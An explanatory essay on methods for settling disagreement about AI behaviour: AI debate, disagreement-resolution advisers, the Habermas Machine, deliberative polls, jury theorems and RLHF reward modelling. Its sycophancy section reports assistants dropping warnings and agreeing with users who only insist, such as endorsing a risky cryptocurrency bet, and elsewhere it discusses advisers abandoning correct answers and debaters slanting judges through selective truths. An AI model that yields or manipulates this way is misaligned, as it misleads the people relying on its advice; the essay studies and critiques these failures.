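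The experiment can't show whether a different judge would pick a different winner, because Claude 3.5 Haiku was always the judge, and the researchers told it to be objective instead of giving it the personality they had described. It chose the same side in about 78% of repeated consultancies and 85% of repeated debates on a question, whichever models were arguing. Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that its prior beliefs mattered a lot. But some of the dilemmas were easy, such as whether a judge should take a bribe, and on those any sensible judge would keep choosing the same side. A better test would show the same transcripts to people with different values.

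Debaters can also influence the judge's values without lying. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that a judge who reads only accurate statements and reaches a correct verdict may still get a slanted view of the evidence, because the debaters choose which truths to present. In the hospital debate, one system could describe a patient who died because nobody could see her allergy records, and the other could describe thousands of people whose diagnoses were published by criminals. Both stories could be true, and the judge's view of how much a failure matters might depend on which was told better.

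### What a judge would think after hearing the arguments

Irving and Askell defend using debate for questions of value, without assuming that such questions have one right answer for everyone. They want AI systems to act on what people would say if they knew more, had longer to think and were free of bias, a version of reflective equilibrium. They expect people to disagree even then. A debate is supposed to bring a judge closer to those conditions by presenting the best case on each side. The judge then answers "Do you prefer A or B in light of these arguments?" rather than just "Do you prefer A or B?" If Ruth still approves the update after reading the strongest objections, her approval is better evidence of what she values than her first reaction.

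Irving and Askell propose a test of whether debate can correct a bias. Researchers once answered real job advertisements with about 5,000 invented CVs, and employers' responses depended partly on whether the applicant's name sounded white or African American. Irving and Askell suggest asking people to judge similar CVs, with a short debate added. An argument that relied on the applicant's name might look so plainly racist that it would deter some judges from discriminating. The experimenters don't need to know which applicant deserves the job, because most people accept that the name shouldn't matter. They can therefore measure some improvements in moral judgement without knowing all the right answers.

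Debate could also make a judge worse. Irving and Askell describe it as an amplifier. It may help judges who are willing to revise a prejudice, but debaters can win over prejudiced judges by flattering them. Irving and Askell suspect that debate works when judges are above some threshold of ability, but they don't know whether people are above it. Irving and colleagues had a similar doubt in 2018. They thought someone could easily believe that debate can settle whether a picture shows a cat or a dog, but doubt that it can talk people out of mistaken moral sentiments.

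Critics also doubt that the comparison with Go extends to moral questions. An amateur can judge a game between professionals because everyone knows the rules and how to count the score. The only difficult part is searching through the possible moves, and the professionals do that. Moral debates would be similar if people knew what makes an argument good and needed help only with finding the best ones, but it isn't clear that they do. People sometimes accept arguments and later regret it, and debaters trained to win will look for such arguments. Developers could try to train judges to resist these arguments, but they would first have to decide which arguments people *ought* to resist, and the critics say that this is most of the original problem.

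A defender of debate could reply that judges don't need to know all the rules, only to recognise a bad argument once an opponent points out the flaw. That is plausible for a misquoted statistic, but less so for the story of the patient with the allergies. Ruth might call the story manipulative, because one vivid death shouldn't outweigh everyone's privacy. Daniel might say it reminds people how much harm a few minutes without records can do. They would disagree about the argument's fairness for much the same reason they disagreed about the update, and the judge would have to take a side on that too.

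Irving and colleagues allow a debater to argue that a question has no confident answer, and they want judges to reward this when the debater can justify it. A debater could say that Bali and Alaska are too different to compare. At the hospital, it could argue that the decision depends on how much weight to give privacy, and that reasonable people disagree. If the judge accepted the argument, the hospital would at least learn what it had to decide. But if Ruth is the judge and thinks the weight is obvious, the debater will do better to agree with her.

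A more cautious plan is to use debate only for questions with firmer rules. People would first settle by other means what they want an AI system to do, and debaters would then argue only about whether a particular system does it. Judges could still make mistakes and miss flaws in long arguments, but the winner would depend less on the judge's values.

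## Reaching consensus

People can settle what they want an AI system to do by talking until they agree. Suppose Ruth and Daniel disagree about the hospital update at the start of the evening, but both approve it by the end. Daniel may have been *persuaded* that he was wrong about the backup after seeing the backup log. He and Ruth may have *compromised*, with Ruth agreeing to print the emergency ward's records first. Or Daniel may have *given in* because Ruth is senior to him and he was tired of arguing. The hospital's log would show the same two approvals in all three cases.

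A factual dispute calls for persuasion rather than compromise. If Ruth believes that a backup finished and Daniel believes that it failed, they can't settle the matter by agreeing that it half finished. Two people who put the chance that an update will fail at 2% and 10% might both move to 6%. This is reasonable if each treats the other's estimate as evidence, since each has then persuaded the other, but they learn nothing about the update if they choose 6% just to end the discussion.

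Compromise can suit a dispute about values, because neither side has to be wrong. Printing the records gives Daniel most of what he wants and requires Ruth to give up little. But if one side wants something unjust, giving them half of it may be unjust too.

Giving in is a poor way to settle either kind of dispute. If Daniel gives in about the backup, the hospital loses whatever he knew about it, and if he gives in about patient safety, the decision reflects how tired he was. Accepting a vote or a manager's ruling is different because he could still say openly that he disagrees.

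### Advisers that can change their answers

In a debate, each AI system must defend its answer to the end, even after its opponent has refuted it. *Disagreement resolution*, the method that Jiang and colleagues propose, adapts double crux for AI models and lets them change sides:

1. Two models, the advisers, answer a multiple-choice question separately and give their reasons. The experiment uses only questions on which one is right and the other is wrong.
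2. Each adviser reads the other's reasoning, lists the points on which they conflict, and says who has the stronger argument on each.
3. Each keeps its answer or adopts the other's, and rates its confidence as low, medium or high.
4. They repeat this until they agree, or for at most five turns.
5. A weaker model, the judge, reads their final reasoning and chooses an answer. It may reject an answer on which they agree.

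In one question, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 had to name an intermediate result in making 24 from 3, 3, 7 and 7, using each number exactly once. GPT-4o answered 6, from 3 + 3, and suggested multiplying 3 by 7 and adding 3. Claude Sonnet 4 answered 3/7, because (3 + 3/7) × 7 = 24. The crux is whether GPT-4o's method uses all four numbers, and even a weak judge can check that it uses only three.

Jiang and colleagues used 620 expert-level questions. They paired GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4 as advisers, and GLM-4.6 with Kimi K2 Thinking. The judges were GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B. The table gives average accuracy across all combinations of advisers, judges and question sets.

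| Source of the answer | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6 |
| Judge after a debate | 49.2 |
| Judge after reading the advisers' separate arguments | 57.0 |
| Judge after disagreement resolution | 62.1 |
| Stronger adviser alone | 64.6 |

Disagreement resolution beat debate by 12.9 percentage points, but debate did very badly here. In every case, one of the two advisers was right, so choosing between them at random would have scored 50%. A judge who ignored the discussion and always accepted the stronger adviser's answer would have done slightly better than one who used disagreement resolution.

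A defender could reply that a judge doesn't always know which adviser is stronger. Jiang and colleagues also ran a version in which each adviser was right about half the time, so always following the same one would score about 50%. Averaged over the same combinations, disagreement resolution scored about 59% in this version and debate about 42%. This result is better evidence that the discussion itself helped.

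The advantage depended on how strong the judge was. In a further comparison that added GPT-4 as a judge, the weakest judges did 6.3 points better with disagreement resolution than with debate, but stronger judges did about 3 points better with debate. Jiang and colleagues suggest that stronger judges can learn from the conflict between two debaters, while weaker ones find it easier to check an agreed answer.

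### Agreement on the wrong answer

The judges hardly checked the agreed answers, though. When the advisers agreed, GPT-4o-mini accepted their answer in 605 of 607 cases. Its accuracy therefore roughly matches how often the advisers agreed on the right answer, which implies that about 40% of the agreements between GPT-4o and Claude were wrong, and about 30% of those between GLM and Kimi. Jiang and colleagues call this an *agreement trap*. In every such case, one adviser had started with the right answer and abandoned it.

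The worst results came on the hardest questions, when GPT-4o and Claude were the advisers. Judges scored under 39% after disagreement resolution and at least 56% after reading the two advisers' separate arguments, while Claude alone scored 64%.

Some of these agreements look more like giving in than persuasion. GPT-4o switched to the other adviser's answer in 86% of its moves. Half of its moves were from a wrong answer to the right one, but 36% were from the right answer to a wrong one. The advisers' reported confidence was little help in spotting errors, because it was mostly high even when they ended a turn with a wrong answer.

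Groups of language models may agree too easily in general. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, took 100 groups of people who had discussed a logic puzzle and built a matching group of AI agents for each, giving every agent one participant's initial answer. Between 24% and 57% of the human groups reached full consensus, depending on how Shao scored them. About a fifth of the people never posted anything, which complicates the comparison. But even in groups matched for participation, the agents' rate of full consensus was 34 or 44 percentage points higher than the people's, depending on the type of model. Whether the agents reached consensus also didn't indicate whether they were right.

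Jiang and colleagues assume that the advisers reason honestly, and say that dishonest ones would undermine debate and disagreement resolution to a similar extent. This seems to understate the harm to disagreement resolution, because a dishonest adviser only has to win over its partner and the judge will almost certainly follow, whereas a dishonest debater faces an opponent who keeps objecting until the verdict. Jiang and colleagues also didn't train the advisers with this method. If developers rewarded advisers for agreeing, the advisers might learn to agree sooner without being right more often.

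### How the Habermas Machine drafts a statement

Policy disputes usually have no answer key, so a mediator can aim for a statement that people on different sides will endorse. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested the Habermas Machine on more than 5,000 people in the United Kingdom. A typical discussion took about fifteen minutes and had five participants, who never spoke to each other. Each privately wrote 10 to 200 words on a question, such as whether the state should privatise the National Health Service. The machine then drafted sixteen statements and held its simulated election, under a rule that keeps very similar statements from splitting the vote. It repeated this to produce several winners, which the participants rated and ranked themselves. They then criticised the top-ranked statement, rated and ranked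 revised statements, and chose between the original winner and the revised one.

*A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026), which reuses some of the data, explains that participants gave each statement one rating for how much they agreed with it and another for its quality. Someone could therefore rate a statement as well written and still disagree with it.

In one experiment, 75 groups compared the machine's statements with those of a human mediator, a randomly chosen participant whom the researchers trained and paid a bonus for winning. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. The mediators were amateurs, so this doesn't show that the machine would beat a professional. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative than the mediators', but no better at including the minority's view.

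In the main experiments, participants preferred the statement revised in response to the criticisms over the first statement about two-thirds of the time. Tessler and colleagues also used a language model to estimate where each text lay between "agree" and "disagree". The minority made up 29% of a divided group on average, and their opinions received 29% of the weight in the first statement and 36% in the revised one.

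Groups also became less divided. The researchers measured division by subtracting the percentage of a group on the smaller side of an issue from the percentage on the larger side, so a 4–1 split scores 60 and a 3–2 split scores 20. The average score rose by about 8 points. In a group of five, one person switching to the larger side raises the score by 40, so the average change is equivalent to one person switching in every five discussions. In one set of groups, the share with everyone on the same side rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Groups that only read and rated each other's opinions didn't converge.

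This suggests that mediation had an effect that reading other people's opinions didn't, but the mediator may not need to be an AI. In an exploratory analysis, Tessler and colleagues found similar convergence in the rounds that the human mediators won.

They then repeated the procedure with 200 people chosen to represent the UK population, and again found that groups became less divided. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. Views on Brexit didn't change. The same team ran this replication in the same country, so it isn't an independent test.

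### New beliefs, new values or better wording

Participants in the main experiments said that their view had moved closer to the group's in 30.1% of rounds and hadn't changed in 60.3%. Yet in 66.6% of rounds they said that the group's final statement expressed their current view better than the opinion they had written themselves. So in at least 26.9% of rounds (60.3 + 66.6 − 100), participants reported no change of view and still preferred the group's statement. They may have thought that it put their own view better. Tessler and colleagues suggest that people may instead endorse a statement because it fairly reports the discussion, even if they don't agree with all of it.

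The experiment can't show whether people who changed their views had changed their beliefs or their values. Someone who becomes more favourable to a higher minimum wage may have decided that it would destroy fewer jobs than they had thought, or that low pay matters more. A single rating from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" would record the same shift either way. The researchers could have asked participants, before and after, how many jobs they expected a higher wage to destroy and how many lost jobs they would accept.

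Any new beliefs participants formed would also have had a weak basis, because the citizens' assembly left out the expert testimony that such assemblies usually hear, and the Habermas Machine doesn't check facts. If all five participants wrongly believed that a higher minimum wage would have no effect on employment, the group statement could repeat the mistake and they could all endorse it.

People can also agree on a wording without resolving their conflict. Ruth and Daniel might both endorse the statement that "the hospital should install security updates promptly while keeping disruption to patients to a minimum". They would still disagree about tonight's update, because the statement doesn't specify how much disruption is acceptable. Tessler and colleagues found the machine's statements informative in small groups, but warned in 2026 that optimising for endorsement in very large groups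 might produce short, bland ones.

*AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) points out that developers could instruct the Habermas Machine to describe where people disagree, which would be a fairly simple remedy for this problem. The machine could then write that Ruth and Daniel both want the update but disagree about an outage during the night shift. That statement would be less satisfying to sign, but it would show the hospital what it still has to decide.

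Other critics question whether deliberation should aim for consensus. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's objection that Habermas never argued for steering deliberation towards consensus. It also summarises Palomo Hernández's view, from *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, that choosing what to optimise assumes an idea of what deliberation is for. *The Deliberative Deficit* recommends "meta-consensus", but a system that maximises endorsement would count that as a failure.

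Participants may also have accepted the statements partly because they thought an AI mediator was objective. MINT Lab's *Letter in Science (2025): 'AI Mediators May Change Deliberative Outcomes'* summarises a reply in which Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg raise this suspicion. The mediator's designers, however, had to choose how to train the models and count the rankings. If Cohen and Kugelberg are right, some participants would withdraw their endorsement once they understood those choices. An experimenter could test this by showing all participants the same statement and telling half of them that a person wrote it.

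### What happens when people talk to each other

Researchers have studied opinion change in *deliberative polls* for longer. The organisers survey a representative sample of people, who then read balanced briefing materials, discuss the issues in small groups and question experts. Afterwards, the organisers survey them again.

In *Beyond Polarization*, Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026) investigated whether participants in such polls reconsider their views or merely conform. Suppose that four people rate a proposal at 1, 4, 6 and 9 out of 10, and that after a discussion their ratings are 3, 4, 6 and 7. The two at the extremes may have just moved towards the middle, as they would if they were conforming. Or the person at 1 may have moved to 6, the one at 4 to 3, the one at 6 to 7 and the one at 9 to 4. The group's ratings are the same in both cases, but in the second the participants' order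 has changed, which suggests that they reconsidered.

Goyal and colleagues measured this reordering with *Kendall's tau*, which is the share of participant pairs whose order stayed the same minus the share whose order reversed. Tau is 1 if nobody changes places. They compared people who deliberated with a control group who only answered the two surveys.

In a 2022 poll on online safety in virtual worlds, with 6,342 participants from 32 countries, the typical tau was 0.248 for people who deliberated, meaning that about 38% of pairs reversed their order. It was 0.296 for the control group, meaning that about 35% did. People who deliberated changed places more on 69 of the 71 questions, but the difference was small. So most of the reordering happened even without discussion, probably because people often answer the same survey question differently on different days.

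Deliberation did not reliably bring people's opinions closer together. Among those who deliberated, the spread of opinions grew on 28 of the 71 questions and shrank on 43. In the control group, it grew on only two. In a second poll, on generative AI, it grew on 4 of 44 questions among people who deliberated. A mediator who seeks agreement may therefore produce a different result from an open discussion of the same question, even if both treat everyone fairly.

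To learn what changes people's minds, Goyal and colleagues used language models to label 6,232 remarks from a third poll, about political, climate and economic reforms in the United States. Groups moved further towards a proposal when their members had spoken more strongly for it. The same was true of participants who had said nothing about it. The link was stronger when speakers backed up their remarks, but whether a remark added anything new made no clear difference.

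These results fit the hopeful view that people respond to reasons. But a remark only had to include examples or anecdotes to be labelled well supported, so a group that moved towards a well-argued position may have been persuaded by a misleading anecdote rather than good evidence. This poll also had no control group, and silent participants may have followed what sounded like the majority.

Letting people think before they meet might reduce conformity. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) describes an experiment in which an AI system first helped some participants reflect on their own opinions. During the later discussion, the gap between the most extreme opinions in their groups narrowed by 0.56 points, compared with 0.37 in the control groups. The overall direction of movement was no different, so the AI doesn't seem to have pushed people to one side.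 Greater convergence after private reflection is somewhat reassuring, but we can't tell from the gap alone whether people persuaded each other or compromised.

### Assistants that agree with everyone

An AI assistant can also hide a conflict of values before the people concerned have met. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* sets out how this could happen:

1. The people who compare responses for RLHF often prefer one that agrees with the user.
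2. The reward model learns this preference, and training makes the assistant more agreeable.
3. The assistant then moves towards whatever view each user expresses.
4. Across all its users, the assistant expresses many different views, so it seems to represent a range of values.
5. But each user meets only their own view, and never learns that reasonable people disagree.

Suppose Ruth asks an assistant about the update and says that privacy comes first, and the assistant gives in and agrees. An hour later it gives in to Daniel too, agreeing that patients come first. Ruth and Daniel both arrive at the meeting more confident, but neither has heard the other's case. The paper calls this *sycophantic consensus*.

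The researchers tested the idea with 198 short conversations with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 100 with GPT-4o. In each, the user made a contested claim and then insisted on it without offering a new reason. In one example, a user wants to put an entire emergency fund into a single cryptocurrency. The assistant warns against it, the user replies that the assistant is being too cautious, and the assistant then says going ahead makes sense.

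Claude moved towards the user's view in 73% of conversations and GPT-4o in 81%. When Claude changed its position, human coders judged that it had simply yielded 49% of the time and had good reasons 18%. The figures for GPT-4o were 62% and 11%. Both models did best on questions with checkable facts and worst on personal and professional matters, where the user's claim was about values.

That pattern is what the argument predicts, but the study is small, and both models are old by late-2026 standards. The researchers wrote the conversations themselves. They also told the coders to count ambiguous changes as giving in. The paper describes its figures for giving in as a minimum, but this rule would tend to make them too high.

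It is also less clear what an assistant should do when the dispute is about values. If a user insists that a cryptocurrency is "a sure thing", the assistant shouldn't agree, because that is false. But if the user accepts the risk and cares more about a chance of wealth than about security, it is their money, and dropping the objection may respect their choice. The assistant has more reason to resist when the decision affects other people, as Ruth's does. It could help her make her case and still mention that some of her colleagues will worry more about patients during the outage. Similarly, the paper recommends that assistants point out conflicts of value, admit that their own view is one of several, and change it only for a reason.

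### Agreement as a source of legitimacy

An agreement can give people a reason to accept a decision even if it doesn't prove who was right. In the theory of deliberative democracy, as the Carnegie Endowment (2026) summarises it, collective decisions get their legitimacy from the quality of the reasoning behind them and not merely from adding up preferences. On this view, people have more reason to accept a decision they dislike if they could question it and others had to answer them.

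Tessler and colleagues describe a case where this seems to have worked. In the early 2000s, the US system for allocating donated kidneys mainly considered how long patients had waited and how many years of life a transplant would probably add. Critics asked whether this was unfair to older people and whether it ignored medical urgency. After many rounds of public consultation, patients, doctors and other experts settled on a formula that weighs ten factors. Weighing extra years of life for one patient against another's urgent need was a question of value, so agreement among the people affected was a good reason to choose one set of weights over another. Reaching that agreement took twenty years, which helps explain the interest in faster, AI-assisted methods.

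An agreement has little legitimacy if people sign it because they are tired or because they wrongly believe that a machine is neutral. The evidence about the Habermas Machine is encouraging on pressure, at least, since participants said afterwards that they had almost never felt pushed towards a view. But nothing important depended on their answers. If the government had promised to act on the result, they might have argued harder or misrepresented their opinions to influence it.

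People who didn't take part in a deliberation may have less reason to accept its result. *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy* discusses an objection to deliberative polls from the philosopher Cristina Lafont. If a representative sample of the public changes its mind while deliberating, its members no longer think as the rest of the public does, and many outsiders won't feel the result represents them. The same applies if a developer asks a few hundred people to agree on how an AI system should behave and then releases it to millions. The developer could publish the group's reasons and remaining disagreements alongside its conclusions, so outsiders could at least see whether anyone argued for their side.

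## Combining many people's preferences

Most people who use an AI system will never take part in a deliberation about how it should behave. Developers can still ask many people for separate judgements and combine them, as an election combines votes. The right way to combine them depends on what a vote is supposed to represent.

If eleven engineers at a hospital vote on whether last night's backup finished, each vote is evidence about the right answer, and the hospital wants to know how far to trust the majority. Votes on where to have dinner state what each person wants, so the people who lose haven't made a mistake.

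### Votes as evidence

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet proved the first *jury theorem*, which applies to votes like the engineers'. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains that it concerns a majority vote between two options. It assumes that voters are competent (each is more likely to be right than wrong) and independent (one voter's mistake doesn't make another's more likely). Under these assumptions, a larger group is more likely to reach the right answer, and a very large one is almost certain to.

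Suppose each engineer is right 60% of the time. With three engineers, the chance that all are right is 0.6³, or 21.6%, and the chance that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or 43.2%, so the majority is right about 65% of the time. The same calculation gives about 75% for eleven engineers and 98% for 101.

A larger majority is also more likely to be right. By Bayes' rule, each vote for an answer multiplies the odds that it is right by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each vote against divides them by 1.5. If the odds start even, a 6–5 vote makes the majority's answer 60% likely, an 8–3 vote makes it 88% likely, and a unanimous vote makes it 99% likely.

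This calculation also shows when majority voting is a mistake. An engineer who is right 90% of the time multiplies the odds by 9, while five who are each right 60% of the time together multiply them by only 7.6. If the first engineer disagrees with the other five, the hospital should believe the first. Fazelpour and Fleisher criticise the common assumption that disagreement matters only on subjective tasks, partly because majority voting can discard the labels of the people who know most, such as annotators whose experience helps them recognise hate speech that others miss.

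Shared errors do more damage. Suppose that in half of all cases the backup log is straightforward and each engineer is right 90% of the time. In the other half, the log contains a misleading entry and each engineer is right only 30% of the time. Each engineer is then right 60% of the time overall. A majority of eleven will almost always be right about the straightforward logs but will be right about only 8% of the misleading ones. That makes the group right 54% of the time overall, which is worse than one engineer alone, and adding more engineers would bring it down towards 50%.

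In *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann argue that competence and independence tend to conflict, and that the theorem's conclusion that huge groups are almost certain to be right rests on unjustified premises. People often become competent by learning the same facts and methods, which can also lead them into the same mistakes. Dietrich and Spiekermann still defend the more modest claim that larger groups are more reliable. In the example, eleven engineers do worse than one because misleading logs are so common. If only one log in ten were misleading, a majority of eleven would be right about 91% of the time and a single engineer 84%.

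### Nine AI judges worth two

Developers increasingly use AI models in place of human annotators, and these models make many of the same errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli took the most common answer among 100 people as the right one. On 1,000 pairs of sentences, the models' majority was right 72.0% of the time and the best single model 71.8%. If their errors had been independent, the majority would have been right about 94% of the time, even allowing for some pairs being harder than others.

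A formula from survey statistics converts the nine votes into an equivalent number of independent ones:

effective votes = *k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × *c*)

Here *k* is the number of judges and *c* is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the result is 9 ÷ 4.13, or about 2.2. Kohli could not have raised the result above 1 ÷ 0.391, or about 2.6, by adding more models unless the new ones made different mistakes. Choosing models from different companies hardly helped, and asking them to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike.

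Unanimity was also weaker evidence than it looked. All nine models agreed on 319 pairs and were wrong on 9% of them, whereas independent judges would have been wrong on roughly 0.02%. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) similarly finds that ten AI judges provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones, even when all ten agreed.

Kohli estimates that ten people's answers to the same questions were worth four to six independent votes. The comparison with models favours people somewhat, because the right answer was whatever most people said. A model that disagreed with the majority on an ambiguous pair may not have been wrong.

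### Votes as statements of what people want

Suppose 60 of 100 residents want a playground in their park and 40 want a quiet garden. If the split were 90 to 10, the council would have a stronger reason to build the playground, because doing so would disappoint fewer people. But the larger majority would not be better evidence that the others were mistaken, because each resident is saying what they want, and the ten who want a garden are presumably right about that.

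Adding more votes also doesn't help in the way it helps a jury. A survey of 10,000 residents would give a more precise estimate of the share who want a playground, about 60%, but it wouldn't make anyone more certain that a playground is the correct choice. Dietrich and Spiekermann call the existence of an objectively correct option the main metaphysical assumption behind jury theorems.

Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, applies a related distinction to the people who label data for AI systems. They may provide evidence about facts or about what the wider community thinks. They may have authority, meaning their choice counts, correct or not, because they fairly represent the population. Or they may only extend the developers' own views to cases the developers have no time to judge.

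These roles require different methods. A developer who wants evidence about facts should choose annotators for their expertise, and can treat agreement among them as a good sign. Annotators with authority should be a representative sample, and the developer should expect them to disagree. Coyne cites OpenAI's 2022 work on InstructGPT as an example of using annotators to extend the developers' views. The researchers said they were aligning the system to their own preferences, and they chose annotators partly for agreeing with them. This suited their aim, but it would have been self-defeating if they had wanted to learn the public's values.

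### How a reward model turns votes into scores

Reward models don't record which kind of vote they were trained on. Most use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. As *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) explains, the formula can estimate players' abilities from the results of their games. Each player has a fixed ability, but luck affects each game, so the weaker player sometimes wins. In RLHF, responses take the place of players:

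probability that an annotator prefers A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Developers adjust the scores until the formula predicts the annotators' choices as well as possible. For a single pair of responses, this means that

score of A − score of B = ln(share choosing A ÷ share choosing B)

If 60% choose A, the gap is ln(0.6 ÷ 0.4), or about 0.41. A 50/50 split gives 0, a 75/25 split gives 1.10 and a 90/10 split gives 2.20.

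The formula assumes that a single set of scores underlies everyone's choices, and *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) lists ways this can be false. One is that preferences can form a cycle. Suppose three annotators rank three responses as A–B–C, B–C–A and C–A–B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The formula fits these choices best when all three responses have the same score, which wrongly predicts an even split on every pair.

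The scores can also misrepresent how much people care. Suppose that 60% of people would score A 2 points above B, and 40% would score B 6 points above A. By the formula, A would win about 53% of comparisons made by randomly chosen people, so a pooled reward model would favour A even though B is better by 1.2 points on average. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes that pooling many people's comparisons applies a particular rule for weighing their interests against each other, usually without anyone having chosen it, rather than recovering a neutral "human preference".

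### One split, three explanations

Suppose 1,000 annotators each compare two responses to the hospital's question about the security update. One response recommends installing it tonight and the other recommends waiting. Six hundred prefer "install" and 400 prefer "wait", so the score gap is 0.41 in favour of installing. Ruth and Daniel's figures from earlier show three ways this could happen. In each, a successful update is worth 1 and waiting is worth 0.

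| Explanation | The 600 who chose "install" | The 400 who chose "wait" | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors | Applied a standard that everyone shares | Misapplied the same standard | Averaging the labels and making the task clearer |
| Values | 2% chance of failure, which costs 20: expected value 0.58 | 2% chance of failure, which costs 100: expected value −1.02 | A compromise, different answers for different people, or a fair decision about whose values count |
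| Beliefs | 2% chance of failure, which costs 20: expected value 0.58 | 10% chance of failure, which costs 20: expected value −1.10 | Finding out the chance of failure |

If the split comes from errors that people make independently, 600 votes out of 1,000 are overwhelming evidence that installing is right, and the developer can safely train the model to recommend it.

If the disagreement comes from values, the 400 people in the minority haven't made a mistake, and a developer who treats their preferences as noise sides with the majority without giving a reason. Different hospitals could receive different recommendations, but a hospital with one records server needs a single decision and someone with the authority to make it.

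If the disagreement comes from beliefs, the majority may be wrong, because the labels only show which belief is more common. Everyone agrees about how bad a failure would be, so all 1,000 would choose to wait if an engineer established that the chance of failure was 10%, and to install if it was 2%.

Collecting another million labels of the same kind wouldn't reveal which explanation was correct, because a randomly chosen annotator has a 60% chance of choosing "install" under either one. In *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove the general result that if two explanations predict the same split, any test that uses only anonymous choices will be wrong at least half the time under one of them.

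Some annotators may have no preference and choose at random because the form requires an answer. In a 60/40 split, as many as 80% of annotators could be choosing this way. If the other 20% all prefer "install" and half of the 80% happen to pick it, "install" receives 60% of the votes.

*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) advises developers to fix disagreement that comes from mistakes or unclear instructions, and to preserve disagreement that comes from annotators' personal beliefs and experiences. This advice is sensible for errors and values, but it doesn't fit differences in factual belief as well. Those differences come from people's experiences too, but some of the beliefs are false, and a developer shouldn't preserve false beliefs in a model's recommendations.

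### Labels that depend on what people believe

In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) tested whether annotators' beliefs about an AI system affect their preferences. One group of participants first watched a simulated self-driving car drive well, a second watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third watched nothing. All three groups then compared pairs of videos of the car. Each pair showed it driving the same route legally, faster in one video and more cautiously in the other.

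The researchers recruited 259 people and analysed 46 in each group after removing those who failed attention checks. Those who had seen the crash preferred cautious driving more than those who had seen the car drive well (p = 0.015). The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the group that had watched nothing.

Since the researchers assigned people to groups at random, the groups probably had similar values to begin with. Participants who saw the crash also wrote more negative comments about the car's skills, which suggests that the video changed their beliefs. But the video may also have reminded them how terrible crashes are, which could have changed what they cared about.

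Mistaken beliefs of this kind can lead to a worse system. Suppose an annotator prefers a short route along a cliff because they assume the car will always drive perfectly. If the trained car sometimes swerves, rewarding the longer route would have been better. Dandekar and colleagues simulated this with an agent crossing a grid with dangerous squares. They varied how often the agent moved at random and how often the simulated annotator expected it to. In three of the four cases, the agent did best when the annotator's expectation was correct. An agent that never moved at random scored 7.92 with an annotator who knew this, and 3.49 with one who expected a random move 10% of the time.

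### Labels with no stable preference behind them

Some annotators give different answers to nearly the same question. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for this in two existing datasets in which people had rated prompts or responses from 0 to 100. They counted two ratings by the same person as inconsistent if the items were very similar but the ratings differed by at least 15 points. In one dataset 20% of the pairs were inconsistent, and in the other 36% were. One annotator gave the same friendly reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another gave scores of 100 and 0 to two requests for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor, though the requests differed mainly in their technical wording.

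These inconsistencies don't cancel out. In the dataset about harmful prompts, the more consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average. For 18.6% of prompts, removing the least consistent annotators changed whether the majority judged the prompt harmful.

The new verdicts may not be better. Someone who weighs each prompt may be less consistent than someone who rates them all at 100 without thinking. Removing inconsistent people could therefore remove a more permissive view of harm along with the noise. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering improves the final model.

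Developers may also fail to notice that many of their labels are unreliable. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) deliberately reversed a known proportion of the labels used to train reward models. Reversing 10% lowered one model's accuracy by less than a percentage point, which few developers would notice. But reversing about 16% of the labels for that model, or 33% for a larger one, halved the average score gap between better and worse responses.

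### More than one acceptable answer

A comparison also forces annotators to pick a winner when they might have accepted both responses. In *Hidden Consensus*, 20 Malaysian participants judged three AI responses to each of 107 prompts on subjects such as religion, language and work. Three participants saw each prompt, and they could accept as many responses as they liked. For 79% of prompts, at least two of the three responses had majority support. One of the three response positions would have won on only 14 prompts if each prompt could have only one winner, but a majority accepted it on 73.

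The 79% figure is about what chance would produce. Participants accepted 65% of the responses they saw, and a majority meant only two people out of three. If they had accepted responses at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more majority-supported responses. The figure therefore shows that these participants were often willing to accept several answers, but it can't show that the answers reflected different cultural outlooks. The participants' written explanations are better evidence of that. Some participants, for example, valued one response's practical advice about working life and another's attention to national identity.

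The paper's opening example is really a verbal disagreement. Some people say Malaysia became independent in 1957, when the Federation of Malaya did, and others say 1963, when Malaysia was formed. A reward model trained to prefer one date would suppress the other, though the best response would give both and explain the difference.

### Asking the same person again

Asking annotators the same question twice can separate errors from stable differences. In the hospital example, two randomly chosen annotators disagree 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4) whatever the explanation. If the split comes from random errors, one annotator who answers twice will also contradict themselves 48% of the time. If it comes from values or beliefs, they will give the same answer both times. Saravanan and colleagues prove that the difference between the rate of disagreement and the rate of self-contradiction measures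 how much of the disagreement is persistent. Adding a "no preference" option measures how many people were choosing at random only because they had to choose.

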